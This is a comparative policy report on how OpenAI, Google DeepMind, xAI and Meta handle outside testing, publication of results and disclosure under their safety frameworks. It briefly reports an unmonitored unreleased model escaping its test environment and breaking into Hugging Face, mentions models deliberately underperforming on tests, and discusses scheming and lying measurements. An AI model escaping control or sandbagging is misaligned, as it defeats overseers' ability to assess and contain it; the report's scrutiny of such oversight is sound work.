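OpenAI gave these groups better access than ordinary customers had, including early versions of the model and some of its own results. Those working on biology and cybersecurity could use versions with and without safeguards, so they could tell whether a model lacked dangerous knowledge or had it and refused to share it. Several groups could also read the model's chain of thought, the text it produces while working through a problem, which can reveal that a model is deliberately doing badly on a test.

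Separately, OpenAI asked a panel of biology experts to try their own scenarios on a version of GPT-5 that answers any request, however harmful. The experts scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. OpenAI used the scores in its decision to release GPT-5 and reported the exercise in the system card.

OpenAI used a different method for gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download. Testing whether a malicious user could retrain the models to reach the High threshold took large-scale training that few outside groups could carry out. OpenAI therefore ran the experiments itself and asked outsiders to criticise the methods and results over several weeks. It changed the experiments in response, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. This let readers see where the company and its reviewers had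 disagreed, which a brief summary of test results doesn't show.

The Preparedness Framework doesn't guarantee this much outside testing. OpenAI describes the independent evaluations of GPT-5 as a supplement to the tests it ran under the framework. It could give the next model's testers less access, or use no outside testers at all, without breaking the framework's promises, as long as it decided that the model didn't warrant deeper testing.

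### Who may publish the results

Outside testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves their publications. It says it does this to protect confidential information and ensure factual accuracy. But one published contract excerpt requires OpenAI's written approval before any publication or disclosure, and it doesn't limit the company's reasons for refusing.

The same excerpt treats unreleased models and their outputs as confidential, along with any work a tester produces by using them. The restriction applies if the model is not public when the tester wants to publish. If a tester finds that a new model is dangerously good at cyberattacks and OpenAI then cancels the release, the findings stay confidential unless the company gives written permission. The public would therefore learn least about models that OpenAI considered too dangerous to release or kept for internal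 use only.

Another excerpt gives researchers more freedom. It exempts non-commercial research on the publicly released version of a model from confidentiality, and most other restrictions expire after two years. Researchers would still need OpenAI's approval to publish results from the test version, but they could repeat an experiment on the public model and publish that result. However, the public model has safeguards that the test version may have lacked.

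The contracts also make their own terms confidential, so a tester who thought a restriction was unfair might not be free to describe it. It's helpful that OpenAI published these excerpts, but they are only illustrative and don't show which terms applied to METR, Irregular or anyone else who tested GPT-5.

OpenAI has approved several critical kinds of work for publication, including METR's and Irregular's reports on GPT-5 and a report on the earlier model o1 by Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models. OpenAI's power to refuse publication can still influence a tester who hopes for more work. OpenAI offers to pay every outside assessor, in money or in credits for using its models, though some decline. It says payment never depends on the results. The Preparedness Framework has no equivalent of Anthropic's conflict-of-interest rules for reviewers.

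### Complaints about shorter testing

Shortly before OpenAI published version 2, reports appeared that it had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The Decoder quotes Johannes Heidecke, then in charge of preparedness, as responding that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance".

OpenAI's case for automated tests has some merit. The company explains in the framework that it now releases better models more often and needs tests that can keep up, with occasional deeper studies to check that the automated tests are reliable. A computer can run thousands of questions overnight, and repeating a slow study for every minor update would waste scarce experts' time.

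Automation helps outside scrutiny much less. Experts need time to devise their own scenarios, and the review of gpt-oss took several weeks even though OpenAI had already run the experiments. If the company shortens testing before release, outsiders are likely to lose more than internal staff, who can start earlier and already know the systems. OpenAI has set no minimum period for outside testing, so it can cut that period considerably and still comply with the framework.

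In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. The framework gives outsiders no right to inspect how the company carries it out, so they have little means of judging whether any reorganisation affected the internal tests.

### What the legal framework adds

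In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts" when assessing risks or safeguards. This input may include independent evaluations and stress tests, but it may also be commissioned reports, public research or discussions with experts. No event obliges OpenAI to ask for any of it. The framework is weaker on this point than the older Preparedness Framework, which says OpenAI "will" use outside testing once it has decided that such testing is warranted and available.

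It is more specific about reporting. OpenAI will record its risk assessment for each covered model in a Model Report and publish details in a system card or elsewhere when the model launches. For models subject to the EU's AI Act, it will update the report if it has reason to believe its grounds for accepting the risks no longer hold, for example after a serious incident or further training that makes the model more capable.

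OpenAI will also consider every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It won't consider an update necessary if any of these conditions holds:

- The model's capabilities haven't materially changed since the last update.
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU code.

These exceptions make sense for a model that has stayed the same, but the risk from that model can still grow. Criminals may have found new ways around its safeguards, or millions more people may be using it. OpenAI's separate duty to update when its reasoning no longer holds should cover such changes, as long as the company notices them. Anthropic must publish a new Risk Report within six months whether or not it thinks anything has changed.

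OpenAI will also assess the Frontier Governance Framework once a year. It will do the assessment itself, and its legal department will help decide what to consider. As in a compliance review, if OpenAI finds that it has failed to follow the EU code, it will draw up and carry out a plan to fix the problem. The company promises to publish a log of material changes to the framework within 30 days, but it does not promise to publish the assessment or any breach it finds. An outsider reading the log might therefore see that OpenAI had tightened a rule without learning that staff had broken the old one.

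### The unfinished rewrite

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would change the Preparedness Framework. That summer, one of its unreleased models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was also about to finish a much stronger model, Astra, and said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

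OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, cites these two events and the company's rapid research progress as reasons for a broader approach. Much of version 2 concerns whether a model is safe to release, but the Hugging Face incident happened before release. OpenAI wants the revised framework to cover training as well. It paused some training for two weeks, and *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that it was shifting resources towards safety.

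The model that broke into Hugging Face wasn't being monitored. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated the model's capabilities, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). This is a serious problem for a framework in which outside testing depends on OpenAI's own estimate of a model. If that estimate is too low, the company may decide that the model doesn't warrant outside testing.

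Under its new safeguards, OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying behaviour. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A reviewer with access to the logs could check how often OpenAI met these deadlines, but OpenAI hasn't promised to allow such a review.

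Astra also raised a question about compliance with version 2. In that version, OpenAI said it would halt further development at the Critical threshold until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard, and that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had crossed the threshold and judged it safe enough to release under the existing framework. OpenAI had held back a large training run until 28 August, but had continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls.

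OpenAI could argue that it had no duty to halt before it confirmed the result, and that the controls it introduced in August supplied the missing standard. A stricter reader could reply that a company that suspects a model is Critical should stop all work on it until the standard is finished. The public can't tell exactly what OpenAI had specified when each piece of training resumed, but a compliance reviewer could find out from internal records. In the September announcement, OpenAI mentioned external red-teaming without naming the testers, and left further details of its safety testing to the system card.

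There was still no public sign of a revised Preparedness Framework in early December 2026. OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, that it was working on a framework to codify its training practices. It wants written safety documentation before any major reinforcement-learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) continues. Ideally, this would be a "safety case" like those used in aviation, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable. Outside reviewers would then have a complete argument to examine before a model is finished. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, gives a newer account of its safeguards from research to release.

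All OpenAI said in August about the role of outsiders in the rewrite was that "we intend to involve external organizations" and share more of what it learns. It didn't say which organisations, when they would take part, or whether they would check the company's compliance. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes pilot assessments, begun in November, by four groups working inside the company. But version 2's wording, which makes outside assessment optional, still appears to be in force.

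## Google DeepMind: disclosure to governments and model reports

In May 2024, Google DeepMind, the part of Google that develops the Gemini models, became the third company to adopt a safety framework. The current version, 3.1, dates from 17 April 2026, and Rijo (2026) confirmed in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* that it was still the newest in late September. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) promises outsiders less than Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks. It contains no commitment to publish test results or let a third party check compliance, and Google only "aims" to tell a government about a dangerous model. In practice, Google reports far more. It wrote more than 90 pages about Gemini 4 Argon, which it released in October.

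### Outside experts and compliance

Google built the framework around five Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could contribute to severe harm if Google took no precautions. Three concern misuse: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, and manipulation of people's beliefs. The other two concern AI that greatly accelerates or automates AI research. Google sets an alert threshold just below each critical level to flag models that may reach the level before its next full assessment. Version 3.1 added two Tracked Capability Levels for "significant but not severe" harm.

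When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google will assess how close it is to the critical level, "involving internal and external experts as needed". It uses the same phrase for the tracked levels. Elsewhere it says that, where appropriate, it "may engage relevant external actors, including governments". The alert threshold is a fairly definite trigger for an assessment, but Google decides whether to involve outside experts.

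*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of GovAI's staff, criticises the framework for not specifying when or how outside experts would take part, or what information they would receive. The commentary is favourable overall, praising the tracked levels because they make Google manage risks earlier. It also welcomes Google's decision not to write a separate legal compliance document like the ones Anthropic and OpenAI have written.

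Once a model reaches a critical level, Google must write a safety case before releasing it. The framework calls this "an assessable argument", but only an internal "governance function" has to assess it. Outsiders can also assess a safety case if they can read it. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues examined Google DeepMind's public argument that a model was incapable of scheming (secretly working against its overseers). They found the argument unusually explicit about its structure, its dependence on tests and some of the ways it could be wrong. Google doesn't promise to publish future safety cases or show them to an outside reviewer.

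Google promises to check its own compliance. It will review the framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reason to believe that the framework is no longer adequate or that staff haven't followed it. The results go to "the appropriate corporate governance bodies". Google doesn't promise to publish them or to involve an outsider, so the public might not learn of a breach. METR wrote that the first three frameworks all expressed an intention to explore accountability mechanisms such as oversight by third parties or boards. In version 3.1, Google describes only internal oversight.

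That description is one short paragraph. The GovAI commentary points out that it doesn't specify who makes which decisions, who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026), published on the Russian technology site iXBT, reported that 90 specialists who assess Gemini's risks would leave DeepMind in September for the unit that handles public policy and government relations. The move could make them more independent of the researchers whose models they judge, but it also puts them in a department that has to protect Google's political interests.

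### When Google would tell a government

The framework's clause on governments has four conditions:

- **A model has reached a critical level.** An alert threshold or a tracked level isn't enough.
- **The resulting risk is "unmitigated".** If Google believes that its safeguards work, the clause doesn't apply.
- **The risk is "material", and to "overall public safety".** The framework doesn't define either phrase.
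- **Telling the government would "facilitate safety of frontier AI".** Google could meet the first three conditions and still conclude that disclosure wouldn't help.

Google judges whether all four conditions are met. Even if they are, it only "aims to" share relevant information with unnamed "appropriate government authorities", and it sets no deadline. The information "may include" the model's characteristics, test results and plans for reducing the risk, subject to confidentiality and Google's commercial interests. Google DeepMind (2025) already used the words "aim to share" when it announced version 2.0 in February 2025.

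The first condition covers only a model that Google has decided "has reached" the critical level, which leaves out cases of doubt. Google initially couldn't rule out that an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached that level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but concluded after further analysis that it hadn't. A government with classified knowledge of such weapons could have been especially helpful while Google was unsure.

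Another part of the framework forbids Google to release a model at a critical level until the company judges the remaining risk acceptable. If Google follows that rule, a newly released model should almost never meet the second condition. The clause would matter mainly for an unreleased model or one whose safeguards failed later.

If a new Gemini model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, but Google's filters blocked nearly every attempt to use it that way, Google would probably consider the risk mitigated and release the model. Google's clause doesn't cover this case, even though a government might still want to know that the ability existed and that public safety now depended on the filters. Anthropic's old promise to notify the US government whenever a model needed more than basic safeguards would have covered it.

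This clause is weak, but it is the only one of its kind in the three leading developers' main frameworks. Anthropic has dropped its promise, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework never included one. Google also has a testing agreement with CAISI and has signed the White House accord of September 2026, but neither is part of its framework.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google tells the public about its models mainly through model cards, which Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes as providing "essential information". The framework doesn't require these cards, so Google decides when to publish them, which became controversial in spring 2025.

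Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most powerful model, available in late March without a model card. On 2 April, a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day, according to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, Google's head of product for Gemini defended the lack of a card by calling the model an "experimental" release. There was still no card on 9 April, when a Fortune article accused Google of apparently violating its promises to the US government and its Seoul commitment to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks. Google didn't answer Fortune's direct questions about whether the UK institute, AISI, had taken part in the testing.

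Google published a model card on 16 April, about three weeks after the release. According to PauseAI, the card didn't mention outside testing. On 28 April Google added a reference to "third party external testers" but didn't identify them.

Kevin Bankston, an expert on AI governance, told Fortune that the late card and its missing results suggested Google "hadn't finished its safety testing before releasing its most powerful model". He said Google might instead have finished the tests but adopted a policy of withholding the results until the model was available to all its users. Google said it had tested the model before release, which fits the second explanation better, but outsiders couldn't check that claim without the results.

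Whether Google broke the Seoul promise depends on how strictly one reads it. The text sets no deadline for public reports, so Google could argue that a card three weeks late satisfied the promise. But a safety report is most useful when people are deciding whether and how to use a model, and by mid-April they had been using this one for weeks. The "experimental" label is a poor excuse because Google chooses its own labels. In a later edition of the card, Google DeepMind changed the March model's label from "Preview" to "Experimental".

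Because of the exception for experimental models, at least one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, still has no entry in *Model cards*, Google DeepMind's index of its cards. A footnote in the index explains that Google released the model only as an experimental version.

By July 2025 the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card was 17 pages long. *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of an assessment of AI companies by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, counted about eight pages on severe risks and half a page on external evaluations. It also noted that Google planned to publish a detailed technical report only once per model family, after the models had left the preview stage.

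### Reporting on Gemini 3 and Gemini 4

Google was more punctual with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, when, as Mowshowitz noted, the model card and safety results came out with the model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), a separate document on how Google applied the framework, describes the harm Google was worried about in each area and the tests it ran. Google concluded that the model hadn't reached the critical level in any area.

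In its cybersecurity assessment, for example, Google studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years and divided each into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final goal. For each attack, it asked one or two experts what each phase had cost and estimated how much of the work AI could foreseeably automate. It then gave Gemini 3 Pro two sets of hard hacking challenges. The model solved 11 of 12 in the older set but none of the 13 in the newer set from start to finish. Google decided that the model had reached the alert threshold but not the critical level.

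The report also shows where a change to the framework affected the result. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons under the previous version. Gemini 3 Pro didn't reach it under version 3.0, although it scored higher than Deep Think on a set of biology laboratory questions and about the same on a virology test. Google said the new version was better calibrated to real-world harm, and it kept its safeguards as a precaution. Google may well be right, but it changed the threshold and then judged for itself whether the new model reached it. An independent reviewer could have told the public whether the change was justified.

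Google says it chose "specialist independent groups" to test Gemini 3 Pro for their expertise and let them use their own methods. Their findings informed Google's decision on the critical levels. The chemical and biological testers found that the model could save trained people time but offered little to people with less training, and sometimes hindered them. For radiological and nuclear risks, the outside testers rated its potential for misuse "moderate", the second-lowest of four grades. Google reports that all these findings agreed with its own tests.

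The report calls these groups only "the third party evaluator(s)", so readers can't tell how many there were. It does name Panoplia Laboratories, which tested whether AI helped novices with biological laboratory work, but that trial used the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. The AI Agent Index, a public database of AI agents, records that Google mentions outside involvement in testing the Gemini app but names no one.

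Mowshowitz found the testers' anonymity disappointing and couldn't see the reason for it. Some groups may have a good reason, since those that test models for nuclear risks might not want attention. But readers need names to judge whether testers are competent and financially independent, or to ask them whether Google summarised their work fairly. OpenAI named several of the groups that tested GPT-5.

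The outside testers also worked with an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro. Google says the final version was similar and had no material change in capability, but that conclusion comes from its own tests.

Google was more cautious about releasing Gemini 4 Argon. On 30 September 2026 it gave access only to a limited group, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the general release on 13 October. Google's index gives the same date for the model card, and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented the company's approach to safety that day.

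The accompanying report, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), is much longer than the Gemini 2.5 Pro card. It has a section of about a page on independent external testing for each of the three misuse risks. Its table of contents shows no such section in the assessment of whether AI is speeding up Google's own research, where Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration". Outside review would be particularly helpful there because much of the evidence is internal. For example, Google can use its own rate of progress, which outsiders can't easily observe, to decide whether it has reached the critical levels for research. METR was able to question Anthropic's conclusions on the same subject because Anthropic gave it unpublished data.

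Google's model cards for smaller updates can be harder to use because some of the information is in earlier cards. For example, the *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for more about limitations and acceptable use.

### Comparison with weaker developers

A second-tier developer could easily match most of Google's wording, because every company in this comparison already accepted similarly loose terms at Seoul. Google's clause on governments is more specific than the Seoul text but narrower, since it covers only unmitigated dangers, and its "aim to" is hardly firmer than Seoul's "should". Such a developer would go further than Google's framework if it promised to publish test results with every major release or to commission a single outside compliance review.

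Google's framework is firmer than the Seoul text about which models it covers, because its scope doesn't depend on other developers' models. Google defines its frontier models as those whose general capabilities "near or exceed those of other Google models", so Google's best models would remain covered even if rivals overtook them.

Google has a stronger case for being ahead of weaker developers in what it does than in what it promises, given the length of the Argon report and the outside tests of Gemini 3 Pro. Its framework would still let it release its next model without a model card or any outside testing, although California and EU law now limit that freedom. The GovAI commentary suggests Google commit to something like Anthropic's Risk Reports and specify when it will seek outside input.

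## xAI and Meta

xAI and Meta can afford outside reviews, which a small company may struggle to pay for. Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and the rocket company SpaceX has owned it since February 2026. Both companies' models are also close to the leaders' in ability, so if they promise less outside scrutiny than the leaders do, they are choosing to.

Both companies rewrote their frameworks in 2026. In April, Meta added a promise to publish a risk report when it releases a frontier model, but in June, xAI deleted its section on public transparency and third-party review.

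### xAI's framework before and after June 2026

xAI published a draft framework in February 2025, in time for the Paris summit, and said it would update the document within three months. It took six. The final version came out on 20 August. xAI revised it on 30 December 2025 to comply with California's new law, and replaced it with the current version on 30 June 2026.

In the December version, xAI (2025) called third-party review an important way to deal with its models' risks and listed four kinds of information that it "may publish": reviews of its adherence to the framework, benchmark results for major releases, the share of its code that its models write, and a survey of its employees' expectations about AI. The June version (xAI, 2026) has no such list.

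| Subject | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | "Works with" governments, testing firms and academics to find the steps in an attack that safeguards should block | Mentions expert red-teaming and interviews as methods, without promising that the experts will be outsiders |
| Publishing assessments | "May publish" benchmark results and other information | Results "will be documented" |
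| Unredacted material | "May" go to vetted red teams or government agencies, "as necessities dictate" | No equivalent |
| Checking adherence | Regular internal review, which xAI "may publish" | Ongoing internal "legal and compliance reviews" |

The December list used the word "may", so it committed xAI to nothing. It still gave outsiders specific information to ask for, such as the share of code written by AI, which is early evidence of whether AI is speeding up a company's research.

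xAI also removed its numerical limits. In December it would release a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and lied in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers with and without pressure to lie. The second limit was very lax, since a model that lied 49% of the time would have passed. But an outsider with the test results could have checked whether xAI had kept to it. The June version mentions "risk tiers" without defining them, so a compliance reviewer would have much less to work with.

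The newer document is more demanding in some ways. It borrows much of its terminology from the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, which xAI has signed, and describes a fuller process for identifying and estimating risks. xAI says it will release a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. But it promises a full assessment only once a year and says it "may" conduct smaller evaluations in between. It released three new versions of Grok, its main model, between July and September 2026.

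OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework serves the same legal purpose as xAI's document. In it, OpenAI promises to publish details of its risk assessments when models launch. xAI promises only that the results "will be documented", which it could do without showing them to anyone outside the company. OpenAI's wording on outside experts is nearly as loose as xAI's, so the main difference is publication.

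The June framework includes one kind of outside check, the "SOC 2 Type II evaluations" that xAI says support its information security. In such an evaluation, an independent auditor examines whether a company's security controls worked over a period of months. Like OpenAI's security audits, these evaluations don't test whether the model is safe to use. xAI will also report incidents to the authorities where the law requires it. Its testing agreement with CAISI is separate from the framework.

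### Grok 4 and the model cards that followed

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, before it had a final framework, and without a system card. A week later, Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, wrote that xAI claimed to have tested the model internally but hadn't published the results. The company didn't answer questions about it.

The results came out on 20 August, the same day as the final framework. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) identifies biology as the company's greatest concern and reports that Grok 4's abilities there were well above those of human experts. Anyone could have been using the model for six weeks before xAI told the public about this concern. The card describes the safeguards in place in August, which may differ from those at launch. It also cites third-party tests in which Grok 4 was worse than a human professional at carrying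 out complete cyberattacks. In its December framework, xAI relied on outside assessments of this kind to justify having no safeguards against cyberattacks beyond its basic policy of refusing harmful requests.

xAI was more punctual that autumn. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) and xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) both have the same date as the model's release. They reuse a test from the Grok 4 card, in which a second model judges whether Grok refused an internal set of harmful requests. Readers can compare the three models on this test, but they can't repeat it without the requests. For xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published in April, the company also gave outside evaluators an early version of the model so that they could test its refusals.

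The model card for xAI's next major release was also late, though by days rather than weeks. xAI announced Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026 (PYMNTS, *SpaceX Debuts Expanded Version of Grok AI Model*). *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* (Park, 2026) criticised the launch for its lack of safety documentation. The *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), published under the company's newer trading name, SpaceXAI, is dated 14 July.

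One result in that card shows how much test conditions matter. On CyberGym, which measures how well a model can exploit known software flaws, xAI reported 80.4% for Grok 4.5 and 0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The Claude model had refused to try, according to a footnote, so xAI was comparing its model without safeguards to a rival with them. A hurried reader might have concluded that Grok was far more dangerous or far more capable. A month later, SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) could make a fairer comparison because rivals had published scores without safeguards in their own system cards. It used those scores, which put Opus 4.8 at 78.1%, and listed Grok 4.5 at 79.0%.

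The Grok 4.6 card is the most informative of the recent cards. It includes several results that got worse. Grok 4.6 complied with 3.9% of the harmful requests in one standard set, up from 1.5% for Grok 4.5, and its measured dishonesty rose from 0.67% to 1.9%. Five days after publishing the card, xAI corrected four sets of results and recorded the corrections in a changelog.

xAI also gave unnamed outside evaluators an "unrestricted configuration" of Grok 4.6, and reports in a single sentence that they corroborated its internal results on cyberattacks. The card contains no figures from these evaluators, so readers can't tell how closely the two sets of results agreed. It does thank 14 organisations by name for running benchmarks, most of them on coding, office work and engineering.

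The card has two larger gaps. First, it covers only two of the framework's four main areas of risk at length: weapons and cyberattacks. It has no section on harmful manipulation, and the closest it comes to covering loss of control is a pair of tests on honesty and on whether Grok gives in to a user's wrong answer. Second, xAI states that Grok 4.6 is below the framework's "safety thresholds" for dangerous biological knowledge, but the framework in force gives no figure for them. Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on a virology test, and readers cannot tell how close that is to the threshold.

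xAI is unusually open about AI research, perhaps because it treats progress there as a selling point. It reports that an early version of Grok 4.6 spent five hours looking for ways to make its own chat service run faster. The model tried 297 ideas, and three of the resulting changes are now in use. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both treat the automation of AI research as a danger with its own threshold. xAI's framework doesn't include it among the main risks, so nothing in the framework would oblige the company to act on such a result.

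The best independent evidence on Grok's safeguards comes from LatchBio, a biology software company that published its own account of testing Grok 4.6. It gave the model disguised requests for dangerous biological work alongside routine research tasks, to see whether Grok could refuse the dangerous requests without obstructing the routine ones. The version in use at the time did better than any other model LatchBio had tested, and much better than earlier versions. LatchBio ran these tests after the model's initial release. SpaceXAI says outside evaluators such as LatchBio add to its own tests before and after release.

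xAI disclosed less when it announced Grok 4.7 on 21 September. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) has two paragraphs on safety and no link to a model card. The model has a larger base model and "an entirely new safeguard stack", so the evidence about Grok 4.6 may not apply to it. On xAI's *Trust & Safety* page, the company says it publishes detailed cards for each of its frontier models. That is a firmer statement than anything on the subject in its framework, but xAI can edit a web page whenever it likes.

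The leading developers also miss deadlines. Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks late. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accuses OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, including on loss of control. xAI's delay with Grok 4 was twice as long as Google's, and xAI itself considered the model worrying.

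### Can open weights replace promised access?

In its December framework, xAI argued that putting Grok on the social network X made the model's workings transparent, because anyone could comment on its answers. This is a weak form of scrutiny, since users see only the finished product's answers. Meta had a much stronger version of the argument because it had for years published the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of its Llama models. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it on their own computers, retrain it and study its internal workings.

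In its first framework, published on 3 February 2025, Meta (2025) centred its approach to transparency on continuing to release models openly, which it argued would allow "the broader community to independently assess the capabilities" of its models. It made vaguer promises about invited experts, saying it would involve them in workshops "where relevant" and in attempts to make a model misbehave "when appropriate". It also planned to "continue sharing relevant information" in model cards and research papers.

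For some purposes, open weights allow better outside scrutiny than anything the leading developers promise. OpenAI and Anthropic have both kept some power to block what outside testers publish. A researcher who downloads a Llama model needs no invitation and can publish an embarrassing result without asking Meta. Other researchers can repeat the experiment on the same model years later, whereas a company can change or withdraw a model it runs on its own servers.

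But the public gets the weights only on the day of release. Suppose a virologist finds a week later that the model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. If the model runs on the company's servers, the company can block such requests that afternoon. If the weights are public, thousands of people may already have copies, and Meta can't add a filter to them or take them back. Testing after release is therefore least useful for open-weight models, even though they depend on it most. A developer that plans to publish weights has more reason than others to promise outside testing beforehand.

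The community would also struggle to run some of the most important tests. Malicious users can retrain an open model to remove its safeguards or add to its knowledge, so testers need to know how dangerous retraining could make it. Few outside groups can do that much training. OpenAI's handling of gpt-oss, in which outsiders criticised the company's own experiments, shows that a developer can combine open weights with early review.

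Open weights don't help with a compliance review either, because reviewers can't use them to check whether Meta held the expert workshops it described or whether an executive overruled the safety team. They also don't help outsiders assess models that stay private. Under the first framework, Meta wouldn't release a model it rated high risk unless safeguards lowered the risk, so the public could never have tested the models that worried Meta most.

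Another weakness of the argument was that Meta only "intended" to keep publishing weights. Outsiders' access depended on Meta's business strategy, which changed in 2026.

### What changed when Meta closed its models

On 8 April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, and kept the weights private. People could use it in the Meta AI app, but only selected partners could connect their own software to it, according to a copy of the announcement in Brand Spur's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026). This made independent testing difficult because researchers usually use software to send a model thousands of questions. Meta said it hoped to publish the weights of future versions.

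Meta presented a new framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the same day. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes the new version as more rigorous and says it applies to both open and closed models. The framework adds loss of control to the existing risks of cyberattacks and of chemical and biological weapons. It also changes the test for a dangerous model from whether it would "uniquely enable" an attack to whether it would "substantially contribute" to one. Under the old test, Meta could have excused a dangerous model on the grounds that a rival's was just as helpful to attackers.

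Meta promises to publish a preparedness report describing a frontier model's risks when it releases the model. This is the main gain for outsiders, and it compares well with the corresponding promise in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

| | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Each open or closed release of a frontier model, with examples that apply "as appropriate" | A "major" deployment |
| Verb | "Will publish" | "Will release" |
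| Timing | "In a timely manner in connection with the deployment" | With the release, according to its announcement |
| Contents | Risk assessment, test results, safeguards, reasons for the decision, and the time and access that evaluators had | Scope and results of tests, reasons for the decision, and safeguards for models above the High threshold |
| Redactions | Will explain them as far as it safely can | No promise to disclose each one |

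Meta is more specific about what it will publish. It promises to describe its test conditions, including how hard its staff tried to get the best performance out of the model, and the access it gave outside evaluators. Readers should then be able to find out whether those evaluators had only a few days or could only query the finished product. Google DeepMind's framework contains no commitment to publish test results.

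Meta can still delay or avoid a report. It sets no deadline, so it could argue that a report three weeks after launch was "timely". It can also try a new model on a percentage of its users before general release, and even a small percentage could be millions of people. If the model is likely to be more capable than earlier ones in dangerous areas, Meta will make a preliminary assessment before the trial, but it will publish the findings only at full release.

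When Meta updates an existing model, a substantial increase in computing power is one of the triggers for a new report. Computing power is becoming a poor guide to a model's abilities. Fortune (2026) reported Meta's claim that Muse Spark could match its previous model with less than a tenth of the computing power. Other triggers, such as new tools or a crossed risk threshold, should catch models that have improved for different reasons, but they rely more on Meta's judgement.

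Meta also promises to regularly assess the risks of models it uses internally. It will give "relevant authorities" a summary "as appropriate", with faster updates if dangerous capabilities increase unusually quickly. Unlike Google's clause on governments, Meta's applies at any level of risk, so an authority could learn of a problem while it was still developing. Meta doesn't promise to publish these summaries, so the public might not find out.

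Meta barely changed its wording on outside experts, who still take part "where appropriate", although it now acknowledges that it can't properly assess some catastrophic risks without government officials who have specialist knowledge. Its accountability rules describe internal checks, with an internal team overseeing compliance and the board above it. Meta is also developing a procedure for employees to report breaches of the framework, anonymously if they wish. Reports will go to the internal team and to the two executives who can approve a release, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. An employee who thinks one of them broke the rules may hesitate to report it. Both Meta and xAI have since made a pledge on outside audits in the White House accord of September 2026, separately from their frameworks.

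### The reports on Muse

Meta has published at least three reports under the new framework. The first, the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, concluded that the remaining risks of using the model in the Meta AI app were acceptable. A later version of the model reasons for longer by coordinating several agents at once. This kind of change can make a model more dangerous without any new training, and Meta's framework lists new tools and ways of organising a model's work as examples of changes that may call for a new report. Meta wrote one for this version, the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, which found that the model remained in the same risk categories.

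The third is the most significant. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), dated 9 July, disclosed that the updated model had reached Meta's "high risk" threshold before safeguards were applied, though not for loss of control. Meta released the model anyway because it judged that several layers of safeguards had reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". Its framework allows this, and Meta was candid in publishing the higher rating.

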